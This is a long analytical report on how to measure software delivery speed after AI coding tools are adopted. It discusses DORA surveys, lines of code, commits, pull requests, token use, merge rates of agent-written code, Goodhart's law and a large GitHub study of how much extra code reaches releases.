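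Such a survey can show how common different delivery speeds are among respondents, and that those who use AI more tend to report somewhat higher throughput. This is useful evidence against the view that AI adoption generally goes with slower delivery, at least by mid-2025. The survey can't show that AI caused the difference, how many days it saves, or whether companies deliver more features.

Many discussions of DORA's report also cite a 98% increase in merged pull requests, which some wrongly attribute to DORA. The figure comes from *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, which describes Faros AI's own data from engineering systems. In that data, developers also completed 21% more tasks, but their organisations' delivery metrics stayed flat.

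#### Where the gains were larger

DORA looked for conditions that strengthen the link between AI and delivery, and found one for throughput. The link between AI and throughput was stronger in organisations with a clear, well-communicated position on AI use, though DORA was less certain of this than of its other results.

The report's foreword describes an Adidas pilot in an organisation of nearly a thousand developers. Teams that could work independently and got quick feedback reported productivity gains of 20 to 30%, based on commits, pull requests and how fast they delivered features. Teams whose software was tightly bound to the company's central business systems gained little or nothing. The measure mixes activity with delivery, so the 20 to 30% isn't a reliable estimate of how much faster teams released features. But the contrast is what one would expect from Little's law, since a team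 that has to wait for others can't shorten that wait by coding faster.

#### No annual survey in 2026

*DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (Circei, 2026) reports that DORA announced around the start of September that it would not run its annual survey or publish a *State of AI-assisted Software Development* report that year, and that it was moving towards interviews and observation. Circei calls the decision defensible because a yearly survey can't keep up with AI tools, but he runs Waydev, which sells tools for measuring engineering teams and stands to gain from the survey's absence.

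DORA published a report on the return on investment from AI in May 2026. According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), the report describes a dip in productivity over the first one to three months, followed by a rise. If that is right, a company that measures its delivery times only in the first quarter after adoption may well conclude that AI has slowed it down.

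DORA's 2025 survey is still its most recent annual measurement, and it mostly covers an earlier generation of tools. 61% of respondents said they never used AI in agent mode, where the AI works in the background and may change code without direct oversight. The survey is therefore weak evidence about companies whose developers now hand whole tasks to agents every day.

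## Lines of code and the effect of verbose generated code

Counting and timing features takes work, but a company can use version control to count the lines of code its developers added last month in seconds. Lines of code are one of the oldest activity measures in software, and people still use them to argue that AI has made a company faster. They are also unusually easy for AI to distort, because a language model can write the same function in five lines or fifty with almost the same effort.

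### What a line count records

"Lines of code" can mean at least four different numbers. Suppose the accounting company's developers add 5,000 lines in March and delete 3,000:

| Count | What it includes | March |
|---|---|---|
| Lines added | Every new line, including the new version of an edited line | 5,000 |
| Lines changed | Lines added plus lines deleted | 8,000 |
| Net lines | Lines added minus lines deleted | 2,000 |
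| Surviving lines | Lines added in March that are still there on June 30 | 3,900 |

Git shows an edited line as one deletion and one addition, so renaming a variable that appears on 300 lines counts as 300 lines added and 600 changed, with a net change of zero. Tools also differ in what they count as a line. In *Why lines of code fall short as a developer productivity metric*, Bruneaux distinguishes physical lines, which include comments and blank lines, from logical lines, which include only statements and declarations, and notes that neither is standard.

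Programmers distrusted line counts long before AI. In early 1982, managers on Apple's Lisa computer project asked each engineer to report every Friday how many lines they had written that week, Macintosh engineer Andy Hertzfeld recalls in *-2000 Lines of Code*. Bill Atkinson had just rewritten part of the Lisa's graphics software, making it simpler and almost six times as fast with about 2,000 fewer lines. He wrote -2,000 on the form, and after a few more weeks the managers stopped asking him to fill it in. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued in a 1988 lecture that people who count lines should treat them as lines spent rather than lines produced.

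Bruneaux points out that the speed at which a person could think and type used to limit how much code they produced. A team that doubled its line count had therefore put in at least some effort, even if it was misguided. With AI tools, a higher line count is no longer evidence of effort.

Lines of code are still a reasonable measure of size. Bruneaux, an analyst at DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' work, considers them useful for estimating the cost of moving an old system to a new platform, or for assessing the software of a company one might buy. A sudden jump in a codebase's line count is worth investigating, and a pull request of 5,000 lines needs a different kind of review from one of 50. In all these cases the amount of code matters in itself, because someone has to read, move or maintain it.

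### Why generated code tends to be longer

Here is a function from the accounting program that adds up unpaid invoices, with amounts in whole cents:

```python
def unpaid_total(invoices):
    return sum(i.cents for i in invoices if not i.paid)
```

And here is a more verbose version:

```python
def unpaid_total(invoices):
    """Return the total of all unpaid invoices, in cents."""
    # If there are no invoices, the total is zero
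    if len(invoices) == 0:
        return 0

    # Add up the invoices one by one
    total = 0
    for invoice in invoices:
        # Skip invoices that the customer has paid
        if invoice.paid:
            continue
        amount = invoice.cents
        total = total + amount

    # Return the final total
    return total
```

Both versions return the same total for any list of invoices, but the second has 17 lines instead of 2. Even without comments and blank lines, it has 10, or five times as many. The check for an empty list is unnecessary because the loop would give zero anyway.

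A check like this can also hide faults. If it were written as `if not invoices`, which is common in Python, the function would return zero even when a fault elsewhere passed it no list at all. The short version would stop with an error, and a developer would find the fault. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports that GitClear, which sells software for analysing code changes, found 47% more of this kind of error masking in 2026 than in its base year. GitClear's chief executive, William Harding, thinks models do this because working out which inputs a function could receive takes time and tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes).

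Repetition adds lines too. A person who has to write the same 40 lines twice has a good reason to put them in a shared function, but an agent can generate them again. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of model and agent software on 75 tasks, each a chain of five requests in an established Python library. At each request, a good solution would call functions that already existed. The agents read 84% of the relevant library code at the first request but only 35% at the fifth. They nearly always read the functions they had written themselves, yet the share they reused fell from 84% to 69%.

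By the fifth request, 51% of the chains contained at least one function that repeated most of an existing function's logic, up from 14% after the first. Some of this rise is automatic, since a chain with one repetition counts as duplicated from then on. But the share of tests passed barely changed, so a company that only checked whether the agents' code worked wouldn't notice the repetition.

Agents can also add options that nobody asked for. A request for a spreadsheet export may come back with settings for the file format, separator and text encoding, which someone then has to maintain. However, the evidence that this leads to more unused code is weak. Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026) found in *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* that automated warnings about dead, redundant or unused code were about as common in human code as in AI code.

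Some of the extra code is useful. Tests are the clearest case, since they add many lines and no features but help developers catch mistakes before customers do. *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, 2026) reports that regular AI users wrote four times as much test code as non-users. They also produced about four times as much work overall, so tests made up a similar share of it. Error handling can also be useful if it covers errors that can actually happen.

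### What researchers have measured

#### Length

Individual AI-written functions tend to be shorter than human ones. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) reports that model-written code had roughly half as many lines as human code in every language tested. The paper suggests this is mostly because models leave out things such as error handling, unusual cases and input checks. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) gives an average of 142 tokens for a human Python function and 59 for one by Qwen, the most concise model.

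Tran and colleagues, who work at Google, studied 3.52 million code changes made at a large technology company between April 2025 and April 2026. The company's tools recorded which text came from AI as developers wrote it, so the researchers didn't have to guess afterwards. In C++, the median AI-generated change touched 89 lines, compared with 33 for the median human change, but the median AI-generated function was shorter, at 11 lines compared with 15. The AI code also used loops about twice as often and called the standard library less, which means it more often spelled out work that existing functions could do.

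This doesn't prove that AI needs more lines for the same feature, because developers may have used AI for different tasks. A larger share of the AI changes was new code. Two vendors report a similar increase in the size of pull requests. Faros' *AI is making engineers faster. So why does everything feel slower?* reports that pull requests are 51% larger with high AI use than with low AI use, and Bruneaux says that they have nearly doubled in size since before AI tools became widespread. Both increases could come from longer code for the same task or from larger tasks.

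#### Duplication

The largest measured gap comes from agents that work without human review. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had 15 agents build small programs and then extend them repeatedly. It defines verbosity as the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Verbosity averaged 0.44 in the agents' code and 0.19 in 473 human-run Python projects. As the programs grew, duplication rose by 96% while the wasteful patterns became barely more common per line, so duplication was the main problem.

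The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because the researchers based some of the patterns on verbose code they had seen agents write. Better models and instructions also reduce verbosity a good deal. GPT 5.5 scored 0.32. When told to avoid such habits, it scored 0.21, close to the human average, but solved fewer of the tasks. Verbosity generally still rose as the programs grew.

Evidence from real projects is mixed. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared each new function in a pull request with every function already in the codebase and scored its similarity to the closest match. Average similarity was 0.287 for agents' pull requests and 0.153 for human ones, but all 617 pull requests came from a single project. Across a wider set of Python projects, agents and people added almost the same number of lines per change.

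Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, found the opposite. In their data, 27.6% of lines in human-written files were duplicates, compared with 14.3% in AI-generated ones, although the AI files had more comments. They identified AI code by looking for comments in which developers credited a tool, usually ChatGPT. Those developers probably pasted in small pieces and checked them first, so the result is weak evidence about agents that edit a codebase themselves. The two studies also look for different things. Mao and colleagues used a detector for copied text, while Huang and colleagues looked for functions with the same logic in different words, which they say ordinary detectors tend to miss. (Mao and colleagues also found no real difference in length, but they had chosen human samples of similar length.)

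The best-known figures on duplication come from GitClear, whose *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025) covers 211 million changed lines from 2020 to 2024. According to GitClear's *AI Research Background* page, copied code rose from 8% to 18% of changes between 2021 and 2025, while moved code, which GitClear treats as a sign of reuse, fell from 25% to under 10%. *AI Copilot Code Quality* includes projections for 2025, so the final values may be partly forecasts.

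GitClear's 2026 study with GitKraken covers 623 million changes. LeadDev reports that duplication, defined as five or more consecutive meaningful lines that repeat, was 81% above its level before AI. But only a quarter of commits were AI-assisted. If those commits were of ordinary size and nothing else had changed, they would need more than four times the old level of duplication to account for the rise. That gap is larger than either Orlanski or Huang and their colleagues found, so AI is probably not the whole cause, or AI was involved in more commits than GitClear could detect. GitClear also sells tools that measure the problem, so it has a commercial interest in these results.

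#### Churn

Churn is code that developers rewrite or delete soon after adding it. *Coding on Copilot* (Harding and Kloster, 2024), an earlier GitClear report, counts lines that developers revert or update within two weeks. Harding's 2026 report compares developers by how much they used AI, over 2,172 developer-weeks in late 2025. Regular users churned 87 lines a week and non-users churned 9. Regular users also had about four times the output, so their churn relative to output was a little over twice as high.

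Most of the difference in output probably doesn't come from AI. Regular users produced only about 25% more than in the same weeks a year earlier, and Harding thinks they are more likely to be senior engineers, to work at startups, or to use AI in their busiest weeks. The same factors could explain much of the difference in churn.

Faros' *Frequently Asked Questions* reports an 861% increase in churn from low to high AI use, the largest figure in circulation. According to goncalovelosa's *AI Writes Most of Your Code Now. That's the Problem*, Faros defines churn as the ratio of lines deleted to lines added, with no limit on the age of the deleted code. An 861% rise multiplies this ratio by 9.6. A team that used to delete more than about 10 lines for every 100 it added would now delete more than it adds, and its codebase would shrink. This is hard to reconcile with larger pull requests and more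 output, so the figure may be an average skewed by a few extreme teams. Faros, like GitClear, sells measurement software.

Academic studies that follow individual lines give much less dramatic results. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked about 649,000 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 open-source projects until the end of 2025. Agents' lines did not change sooner than human lines in the same projects. Developers changed agents' lines at a rate about 17% lower than human lines when every pull request had equal weight, but there was no significant difference when every line had equal weight.

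A later paper, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), analysed the same projects in 88 ways. Code from tools that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, usually lasted longer than human code. For the autonomous agent Devin, the result depended on the statistical method. In comparisons across projects, 15 of 22 analyses found that Devin's code changed sooner than human code when they treated every line as independent, but only 3 did when they accounted for lines in the same project often changing together.

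Mao and colleagues found more follow-up edits to AI-generated code over 30 and 90 days, concentrated in a minority of commits. Overall, the evidence doesn't support the idea that AI code is generally disposable, though the merge-ready code that agents wrote in mid-2025 may not be typical of what they write now.

None of this gives a company a standard factor for converting lines of AI-generated code into equivalent lines of human-written code, because how much longer the code gets depends on the tool, the instructions, the kind of work and how strictly reviewers cut it back.

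### How longer code improves the ratios

Verbose code also distorts any ratio that has lines in it. Here is an invented team before and after it adopts AI, over periods of equal length:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features delivered | 10 | 11 | +10% |
| Lines added | 20,000 | 44,000 | +120% |
| Bugs | 40 | 55 | +37.5% |
| Lines per feature | 2,000 | 4,000 | +100% |
| Bugs per thousand lines | 2.0 | 1.25 | -37.5% |
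| Bugs per feature | 4 | 5 | +25% |

Customers have only one more feature than before, and 15 more bugs. But a manager who measures output in lines and quality in bugs per thousand lines would report that the team's output has more than doubled and its quality has improved by more than a third. Bugs per thousand lines fell because the number of lines grew faster than the number of bugs. Needless comments and repeated checks rarely contain bugs, so a team can lower its bugs per thousand lines just by adding them.

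Cost per line also falls more than cost per feature. If the team costs $440,000 in each period, its cost per line falls 55%, from $22 to $10, while its cost per feature falls 9%, from $44,000 to $40,000.

Published comparisons can have this problem too. Mao and colleagues report 10.0 automated warnings about possible defects per thousand lines of AI-generated code, and 13.6 for human code. If the AI code needed about 35% more lines to do the same job, the two would have about the same number of warnings per job. Mao and colleagues can't rule this out, because they matched code by length and not by what it did.

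Bugs per feature is a better measure here, since adding a comment to the code doesn't change it. It still has weaknesses, because it rises if features get larger or if new tests find bugs that the team used to miss.

### Repairs and their limits

The easiest way to correct a line count is to exclude third-party libraries that developers copy into the codebase and files that build tools produce, which programmers also call "generated" code even when no AI is involved. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues identify these files mainly by folder names such as "vendor", "node_modules" and "build". Excluding them removed about 24% of the lines in their data, so a company that skips this step could get a badly wrong count. But this step doesn't remove verbose code that an agent writes in ordinary files, and a list of folder names will always miss some files that should be excluded.

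A company can also ignore comments and blank lines, and run all code through the same automatic formatter before counting. For the invoice function, this changes the comparison from 17 lines versus 2 to roughly 10 versus 2. The company should also report the median pull request size alongside the total, because a few huge pull requests can make up much of the total. In Rahman and colleagues' data, one pull request contributed 42% of all the lines from Devin.

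Counting only lines that survive for a set period, such as 90 days, excludes code that developers quickly threw away. It also delays the figures by that period and requires a rule for lines that someone moves or edits. In *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, Gurov (2026) tested the effect of this rule on 32.5 million lines from 120 TypeScript projects. Half of all lines were gone within 1.3 years when moved and rewritten lines counted as dead, compared with 3.0 years when the count followed lines through those changes. Two thirds of the moves happened in 0.6% of commits, so a single reorganisation could badly distort a company's survival figures for that quarter.

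A line can also survive without being needed. Nobody has a pressing reason to delete a redundant comment or an unused option, so all 17 lines of the invoice function could easily last for years. Lines also last longer when developers neglect old code, which may be happening now. LeadDev reports that GitClear found developers updating and removing code more than a year old 74% less than in 2023.

Duplicate detection deals with repetition more directly. A company can count each repeated block once, or track the duplicated share of its codebase over time. Tools that compare text need little computing power, but they miss functions that do the same thing with different code. The method Huang and colleagues used can find these, but it took so much computing power that they applied it to only one project. Some repetition is deliberate, for example in tests that developers keep separate so that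 each is easy to read.

Even with all of these corrections, the company would only have a better estimate of how much code it has. It still wouldn't know how many features that code contains or when customers got them. It is better not to use lines of code to judge delivery speed or to set targets, since developers with an agent can meet any such target within hours.

The line count is still useful alongside the feature list. If lines per feature rise from 2,000 to 4,000, someone should read the code for a few recent features to find out whether the extra lines come from tests, larger features or padding.

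## Commits, pull requests and token use as measures

Companies that stop counting lines of code often count commits and pull requests instead, which GitHub and similar platforms can count just as easily. Many companies now also count the tokens their developers use, since AI providers usually charge by the token. Luo and Guo (2026), in *AI-Era Software Developer Productivity and Performance Metrics*, surveyed practitioners in February 2026 and found that they relied widely on volume measures but had only moderate confidence in them. These counts don't justify even moderate confidence as measures of delivery speed, though each is useful for something else.

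### Commits

A commit count, the number of times anyone saved changes to version control, was a poor measure of output even before AI because it depends heavily on developers' habits and on merging rules. For example, some teams "squash" all the commits in a pull request into one when they merge it. If a team stops doing this, the number of commits on its main branch will jump.

Agents differ in how often they commit. An agent told to commit after every step might split the accounting company's spreadsheet export into a dozen commits, including a few that only repair tests that failed minutes earlier. A developer might have committed the same code in three. Another agent might put the whole export in a single commit, so adopting AI can also lower a team's commit count.

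Commits are still useful for following individual pieces of work. A feature branch with no commits for two weeks has probably stalled, and small, well-described commits make it easier to find the change that broke something.

### Pull requests

A pull request is a somewhat better unit, because someone usually has to approve the change before it joins the main codebase. But a company can count the pull requests its developers open or the ones they merge, and the two can diverge once agents are involved. Take an invented team's figures for a month before and a month after it adopts agents:

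| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests opened | 100 | 160 | +60% |
| Pull requests merged | 90 | 120 | +33% |
| Merged, but only to repair a recent one | 15 | 40 | +167% |
| Merged, everything else | 75 | 80 | +7% |

The number of unmerged pull requests has risen from 10 to 40. Some of these are failures, but others may reflect sensible use of the tools. A developer can give the same task to three agents, merge the best pull request and close the other two. This triples the number of pull requests opened for the task without increasing the number merged.

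Fixes inflate the number of merged pull requests. If a team merges an export feature written by an agent, then a fix for its date format and another for its access rights, it has merged three pull requests but delivered one feature. Third Bit's *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding*, a blog post about measurement mistakes, cites an analysis of more than 300,000 AI-written commits, over 15% of which introduced at least one quality issue. Nearly a quarter of those issues persisted. The rest were eventually removed, and each removal in a separate pull request added to the count.

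A team can label a pull request as a repair if it reverts an earlier one or fixes a bug in code merged in the previous 30 days. The team should also track pull request size, because splitting work into smaller pieces raises the count and the larger pull requests that several vendors report would lower it.

With those corrections, the number of merged pull requests is a reasonable measure of how much a team is changing its codebase. The number opened is a better measure of reviewers' workload, since they may have to read a pull request before rejecting it.

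### Merge rates of agent-written pull requests

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, studied 9,428 closed pull requests by five agents in 489 popular open-source Python projects, up to November 20, 2025. Developers merged 7,293 of them, or 77%. The rate varied widely by agent:

| Agent | Closed pull requests | Share merged |
|---|---|---|
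| OpenAI Codex | 6,057 | 90% |
| Claude Code | 219 | 76% |
| GitHub Copilot | 1,259 | 69% |
| Cursor | 541 | 54% |
| Devin | 1,355 | 38% |

Codex wrote nearly two thirds of the pull requests, so it dominates the average merge rate, which is about 55% without it. Codex's higher rate doesn't necessarily make it the best agent. It lets a developer look at the finished change before opening a pull request, while Copilot's agent starts with a draft, so developers may throw away many of Codex's failures before they enter the data. A company that switches tools could therefore see its merge rate jump even if the new agent's code is no better.

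LinearB, another vendor of engineering metrics, gives a much lower figure. According to a podcast listing on Brapodd, its 2026 benchmarks show AI-assisted pull requests merging at less than half the rate of human ones, so the AI rate is below 50% whatever the human rate is. LinearB's "AI-assisted" category may include quite different work, and I would not expect companies to match open-source projects.

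Mazloomzadeh and colleagues divided the period between each project's first and latest agent-written pull request into four equal parts and found that merge rates stayed fairly stable across them. This is weak evidence about whether the agents improved, because the first part might fall in March for one project and September for another. The data also end a year ago, before the current models were released.

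Developers mostly gave agents repetitive, well-structured tasks. Narrow, clearly defined tasks generally had higher and steadier merge rates than tasks requiring a broad understanding of the project, though the gap was smaller in the last of the four periods. A team's merge rate can therefore fall when the team starts trusting agents with harder work. The rate is most informative when a team compares similar tasks given to the same agent.

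The researchers also compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with the same number by people. The agents' pull requests were about as likely to introduce bugs, or slightly less likely, and most of the differences weren't statistically significant. If that holds elsewhere, repairs should grow roughly in line with merged pull requests, and a team whose repairs grow much faster has a problem worth investigating.

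### Goodhart's law and a team rewarded for pull requests

The economist Charles Goodhart observed, in work on British monetary policy, that statistical relationships tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. The popular version, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops working well once it becomes a target.

Suppose the accounting company offers a bonus to every developer who merges eight pull requests a week. Until now, the count has tracked the amount of work fairly well, because developers opened a pull request when they had something to merge. Now they have a reason to open one whenever they can. They split the spreadsheet export into five parts. They ask agents to correct spelling in comments, update libraries and add tests for code that already has plenty. They approve one another's changes quickly, since everybody benefits. Nobody volunteers for the database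 replacement, which would take a month and produce two pull requests, and developers who spend an afternoon helping a colleague risk missing the bonus.

Developers can do all this without being dishonest, because they could defend each pull request individually. By the end of the quarter, the number of pull requests may have doubled while the company delivers fewer features. The manager also can no longer tell from the count whether developers are really doing more work.

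Agents make this problem much worse, as they do with targets for lines of code, because one agent can produce twenty trivial pull requests in a morning.

Choosing a better target only helps up to a point. Uber uses the number of features shipped per engineer as a measure of value, according to Reock's *State of AI Impact in Engineering*. That is much closer to what customers care about, but a bonus for it would encourage developers to split features or choose easy ones. It is safer to keep all of these counts out of individual pay and appraisals.

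### DX's 400-company comparison

In March 2026, the DX post *AI productivity gains are 10%, not 10x* reported that AI use among DX's customers rose by an average of 65% between November 2024 and February 2026, while pull request throughput rose by only 9.97%. The throughput figure is widely quoted, but Reock, DX's deputy CTO, later changed it to 7.76% in the website version of the post. DX's *New data* gives 7.76% as the median company's gain and 13.1% as the average, which is higher because a few companies had large gains. At the 90th percentile, the gain was about 44%.

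Pull request throughput normally means merged pull requests per engineer per week, but DX's accounts differ on whether this study weighted them. *New data* names TrueThroughput, DX's own measure, which gives more weight to larger and more complex pull requests. A slide in LeadDev's *AI in the SDLC* (2026) also calls the result weighted. But in DX's interview *AI productivity gains*, its chief executive Abi Noda says DX explored TrueThroughput but chose unweighted pull request throughput because more companies use it. Pull requests have grown, so if the count was unweighted, an 8% rise could understate the increase in the amount of code.

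DX chose companies with more than 100 engineers where over 75% of developers used AI coding tools each month, and excluded those with recent mergers, stock market listings or major regulatory changes. It describes them as a random sample "out of 400 companies", so it may have analysed fewer than 400. It also left out teams that set pull request targets for individual engineers. This is a sensible precaution against Goodhart's law, though developers can also try to raise a number that isn't an official target.

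Unlike DORA's survey, the study follows the same organisations over time. However, it had no comparison group without AI, and Noda acknowledges that it is hard to separate AI from other causes. Companies were also already using AI in November 2024, so the 8% is the change that accompanied heavier use and newer tools. The total effect of AI could be larger or smaller.

DX's *AI tooling benchmarks* (2026) does not track the same group of developers from one quarter to the next. Developers who used Cursor daily merged a median of 2.8 pull requests a week in one quarter's data and 4.1 in the next, a rise of 46%. DX had added companies in between, and different developers may have become daily users, so much of the rise could come from changes in the group.

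The 8% is probably also out of date. In Reock's July 2026 report, which covers more than 500 organisations, median TrueThroughput rose 37% in four quarters, from 1.42 to 1.94 weighted pull requests per engineer per week. It grew fastest in the last two quarters. Over the same period, the share of engineering time spent on new features rose only from about 57% to 58%, and developers' own sense of how fast they deliver hardly changed. Neither measure counts features, but they give little reason to think that delivery rose by 37%.

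All the companies are customers of DX's measurement platform, and *New data* ends by inviting readers to schedule a demo. A modest result suits DX, because companies disappointed with AI may pay to find out what is holding them back. This bias at least differs from that of companies selling coding tools, which would prefer a large number.

### Tokens

A token count measures how much text the models processed for a developer, including text sent to them, text they return, and cached text they can reuse without processing it again. Each type has its own price, so two developers with equal counts can have very different bills. An agent uses a lot of tokens when it rereads half the codebase to make a small change, or spends an hour retrying a failed test. A developer who learns to give clearer instructions may need fewer tokens for the same feature.

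Jellyfish's *Is “tokenmaxxing” cost effective?* (2026) compares token use with merged pull requests in the first quarter of 2026. ("Tokenmaxxing" is slang for using as many tokens as possible.) The data cover 12,000 developers at 200 companies, with costs estimated from Anthropic's published prices:

| | Lowest fifth by spending | Highest fifth by spending |
|---|---|---|
| Token cost per developer, whole quarter | about $3 | $1,822 |
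| Merged pull requests per developer | 11 | 23 |
| Token cost per merged pull request | $0.28 | $89.32 |

Jellyfish also looked at about 7,500 developers whose tokens it could match to pull requests. The median developer used about 7 million tokens per pull request, and those in the top tenth used about 69 million. Jellyfish sums this up as nearly ten times the tokens for about twice the throughput. The tenfold figure is per pull request, so someone who merges twice as many pull requests uses about twenty times as many tokens overall. People often misreport it as ten times the tokens in total, as in TechRadar's *How to embrace the spirit of ‘Tokenmaxxing’ without breaking the bank*.

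These numbers don't support Jellyfish's conclusion that extreme token use isn't cost-effective, because they leave out the developers' pay. Suppose a developer costs the company $45,000 a quarter. At 11 pull requests, each one costs about $4,100, almost all of it pay. At 23, each costs about $2,000, even after adding the quarter's $1,822 of tokens to the developer's pay. The extra tokens would therefore be very cost-effective if they caused the extra pull requests.

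The additional tokens may not have caused the additional pull requests, since the heaviest users could be the developers who already coded the most. Jellyfish also didn't check whether the additional pull requests contained more features. The finding is good evidence that token use rises much faster than merged pull requests, and it gives a company no reason to set a token target.

A finance team needs the token count for its budget. A sudden jump in use can also reveal an agent stuck in a loop, or a new way of working that colleagues might want to copy.

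### Targets for AI use at Amazon and elsewhere

Amazon aimed to have more than 80% of its developers use AI tools every week and tracked how much they used them on internal leaderboards, according to Tom's Hardware, which cites the *Financial Times*. Some employees ran an in-house agent platform on trivial tasks to inflate their totals, as Roytburg (2026) describes in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*. Amazon had told staff these totals wouldn't affect performance reviews, but several employees suspected managers were checking the numbers anyway.

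An engineer at Microsoft told The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* about doing similar things to avoid seeming to use too little AI, such as asking it questions that the documentation already answered and having it prototype features that the engineer never intended to build. Roytburg reports that an employee's leaderboard at Meta showed more than 60 trillion tokens used in 30 days. Spread over roughly 85,000 workers, that is about 700 million each, nearly twice the monthly use of a developer at the 90th percentile in Jellyfish's data. It is unknown how much of this use was waste. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, considers the reports about companies' later token budgets overstated, and found no such poor incentives at other organisations.

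Amazon has since dropped its ranking, according to heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, and the Miami Herald describes a move to "normalised deployments", which count AI-assisted code that ships. In October 2026 Amazon also revised its guidance for engineers. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) puts outcomes ahead of the choice of tools. According to *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)* (Neely, 2026), the memo calls token use and adoption rates deeply flawed measures but adds that they currently correlate well with the outcomes that matter. It also recommends watching the lowest tenth of AI adoption to find teams that aren't embracing the tools, so engineers who know this still have a reason to keep their numbers up.

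Such stories show that gaming happens, but not how much. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured it at a large medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to an internal AI assistant. More people tried the assistant after the requirement began, but query counts clustered around 200 a month, and 31% of queries were repeated or unrelated to work.

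The company then lowered the target to 100 at different times in different branches, which let the researchers estimate the effect. Queries fell by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the drop. Useful queries barely changed. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%, perhaps because staff had more time for customers. Most of the staff were not software developers, but developers with a usage target have the same incentive. A low target may be a reasonable way to get people to try a tool, but a company should probably drop it once they have.

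### Acceptable uses of each count

| Count | What it means | How it gets distorted | Acceptable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | Times someone saved changes | Agents split one change into many commits, or combine many changes into one | Spotting stalled work and tracing faults |
| Pull requests opened | Changes submitted for review | Agents produce drafts and alternatives that nobody merges | Estimating reviewers' workload |
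| Pull requests merged | Changes that joined the main codebase | Repairs and smaller pieces raise the count; larger pull requests lower it | Following one team over time, alongside size and repairs |
| Merge rate | Share of closed pull requests that developers merged | It shifts with the choice of tool and the difficulty of tasks | Comparing similar tasks given to the same agent |
| Tokens | Text that models processed | Retries, long sessions and pointless queries raise the count | Budgeting and finding agents stuck in loops |
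| Share of staff using AI | How many people opened the tool | Staff run trivial tasks to meet a target | Finding people who need access or training |

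## Tracing how much extra code reaches a release

Counts of lines, commits and pull requests are poor measures of delivery speed by themselves, but they are more useful when compared. If the same developers write three times as much code but make only 10% more releases, most of the gain was lost before release, and the counts for the stages in between can show roughly where. This shrinking of a gain between code and release is called attenuation.

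Demirer and colleagues measured how much extra code reaches a release for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. The figures here come from the May 27, 2026 version of their paper. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* repeated its main totals in September.

### How the study compares developers

The researchers had to work out when each developer started using each tool. For autocomplete, they used Microsoft's records of people who subscribed to GitHub Copilot in 2022, when Copilot's only AI feature was autocomplete. For Claude Code, they used the date of a developer's first commit to a file named CLAUDE.md, which the tool reads at the start of a conversation. Autonomous agents are easier to spot because they open pull requests under their own account or on branches with a recognisable name.

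Developers often pick up a new tool at the start of a busy spell, which can make any tool look effective. The researchers therefore matched each adopter with a busy developer who never adopted any of the tools. For most tools, the match had opened a pull request on the same calendar date one year earlier. For example, someone who adopted Claude Code on October 14, 2025 would be matched with someone who opened a pull request on October 14, 2024. Among the candidates, the researchers chose the one whose number of commits over the previous 11 weeks was closest to the adopter's.

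The comparison group consists of developers from 2024 because so many were using AI privately by 2025 that a group from the same months would have included many of them. Developers in 2024 could already use autocomplete and chatbots, so the estimates for agents probably measure the gain over older AI tools, not over working without AI.

Each result is an average of individual percentage changes. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2, and another from 100 to 110, the average change is 55%, but their combined total rises only 11%. Total output at a company depends mostly on its busiest developers, so a company shouldn't expect its own totals to rise by the percentages in this study.

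The main results cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption. Activity is misleadingly high at first because people experiment with a new tool. Among adopters of interactive agents, commits jumped by 259% in the first week.

### The gain at each stage

| Weekly output per developer | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
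| Files touched | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Repositories touched | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | no estimate |

A repository holds the code of one project. The column for autonomous agents compares the agents' own output with the developer's earlier output, without a comparison group. These agents can't make releases, but they open pull requests themselves, which probably explains why pull requests rose more than commits.

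Demirer and colleagues add up the columns to get their headline totals of about 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases. These totals combine gains measured in different groups of developers, because the autocomplete figures come from people who adopted it in 2022 and the others from people who adopted agents in 2025.

The release figure is easy to misread. For each week, the researchers take the repositories that a developer has committed to in the past 12 weeks and count how many of them had at least one release. Five releases of the same project in a week count once, and a colleague may have made them. A developer who starts to contribute to more projects will also score higher, even if each project releases as often as before. With interactive agents, repositories touched rose by 26% and releases by 20%, so it is quite possible that individual projects didn't release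 any more often. (The two figures cover different samples, so this comparison is rough.)

The release estimates include only developers who had a release in the 11 weeks before adoption, because the researchers can't calculate a percentage change from zero. These developers account for about 12% of the agent adoptions in the study. The estimates exclude anyone who managed a first release thanks to AI, so the true effect could be larger.

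The 20% is an average of very different results. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code adopters and 38% among adopters of Copilot's autonomous agent, but by about 1% among adopters of Copilot's interactive agent. They didn't rise at all among Codex adopters, even though these developers made 94% more commits of their own. The gap between Claude Code and Codex is too large to be chance, but the tools may have attracted different kinds of developers.

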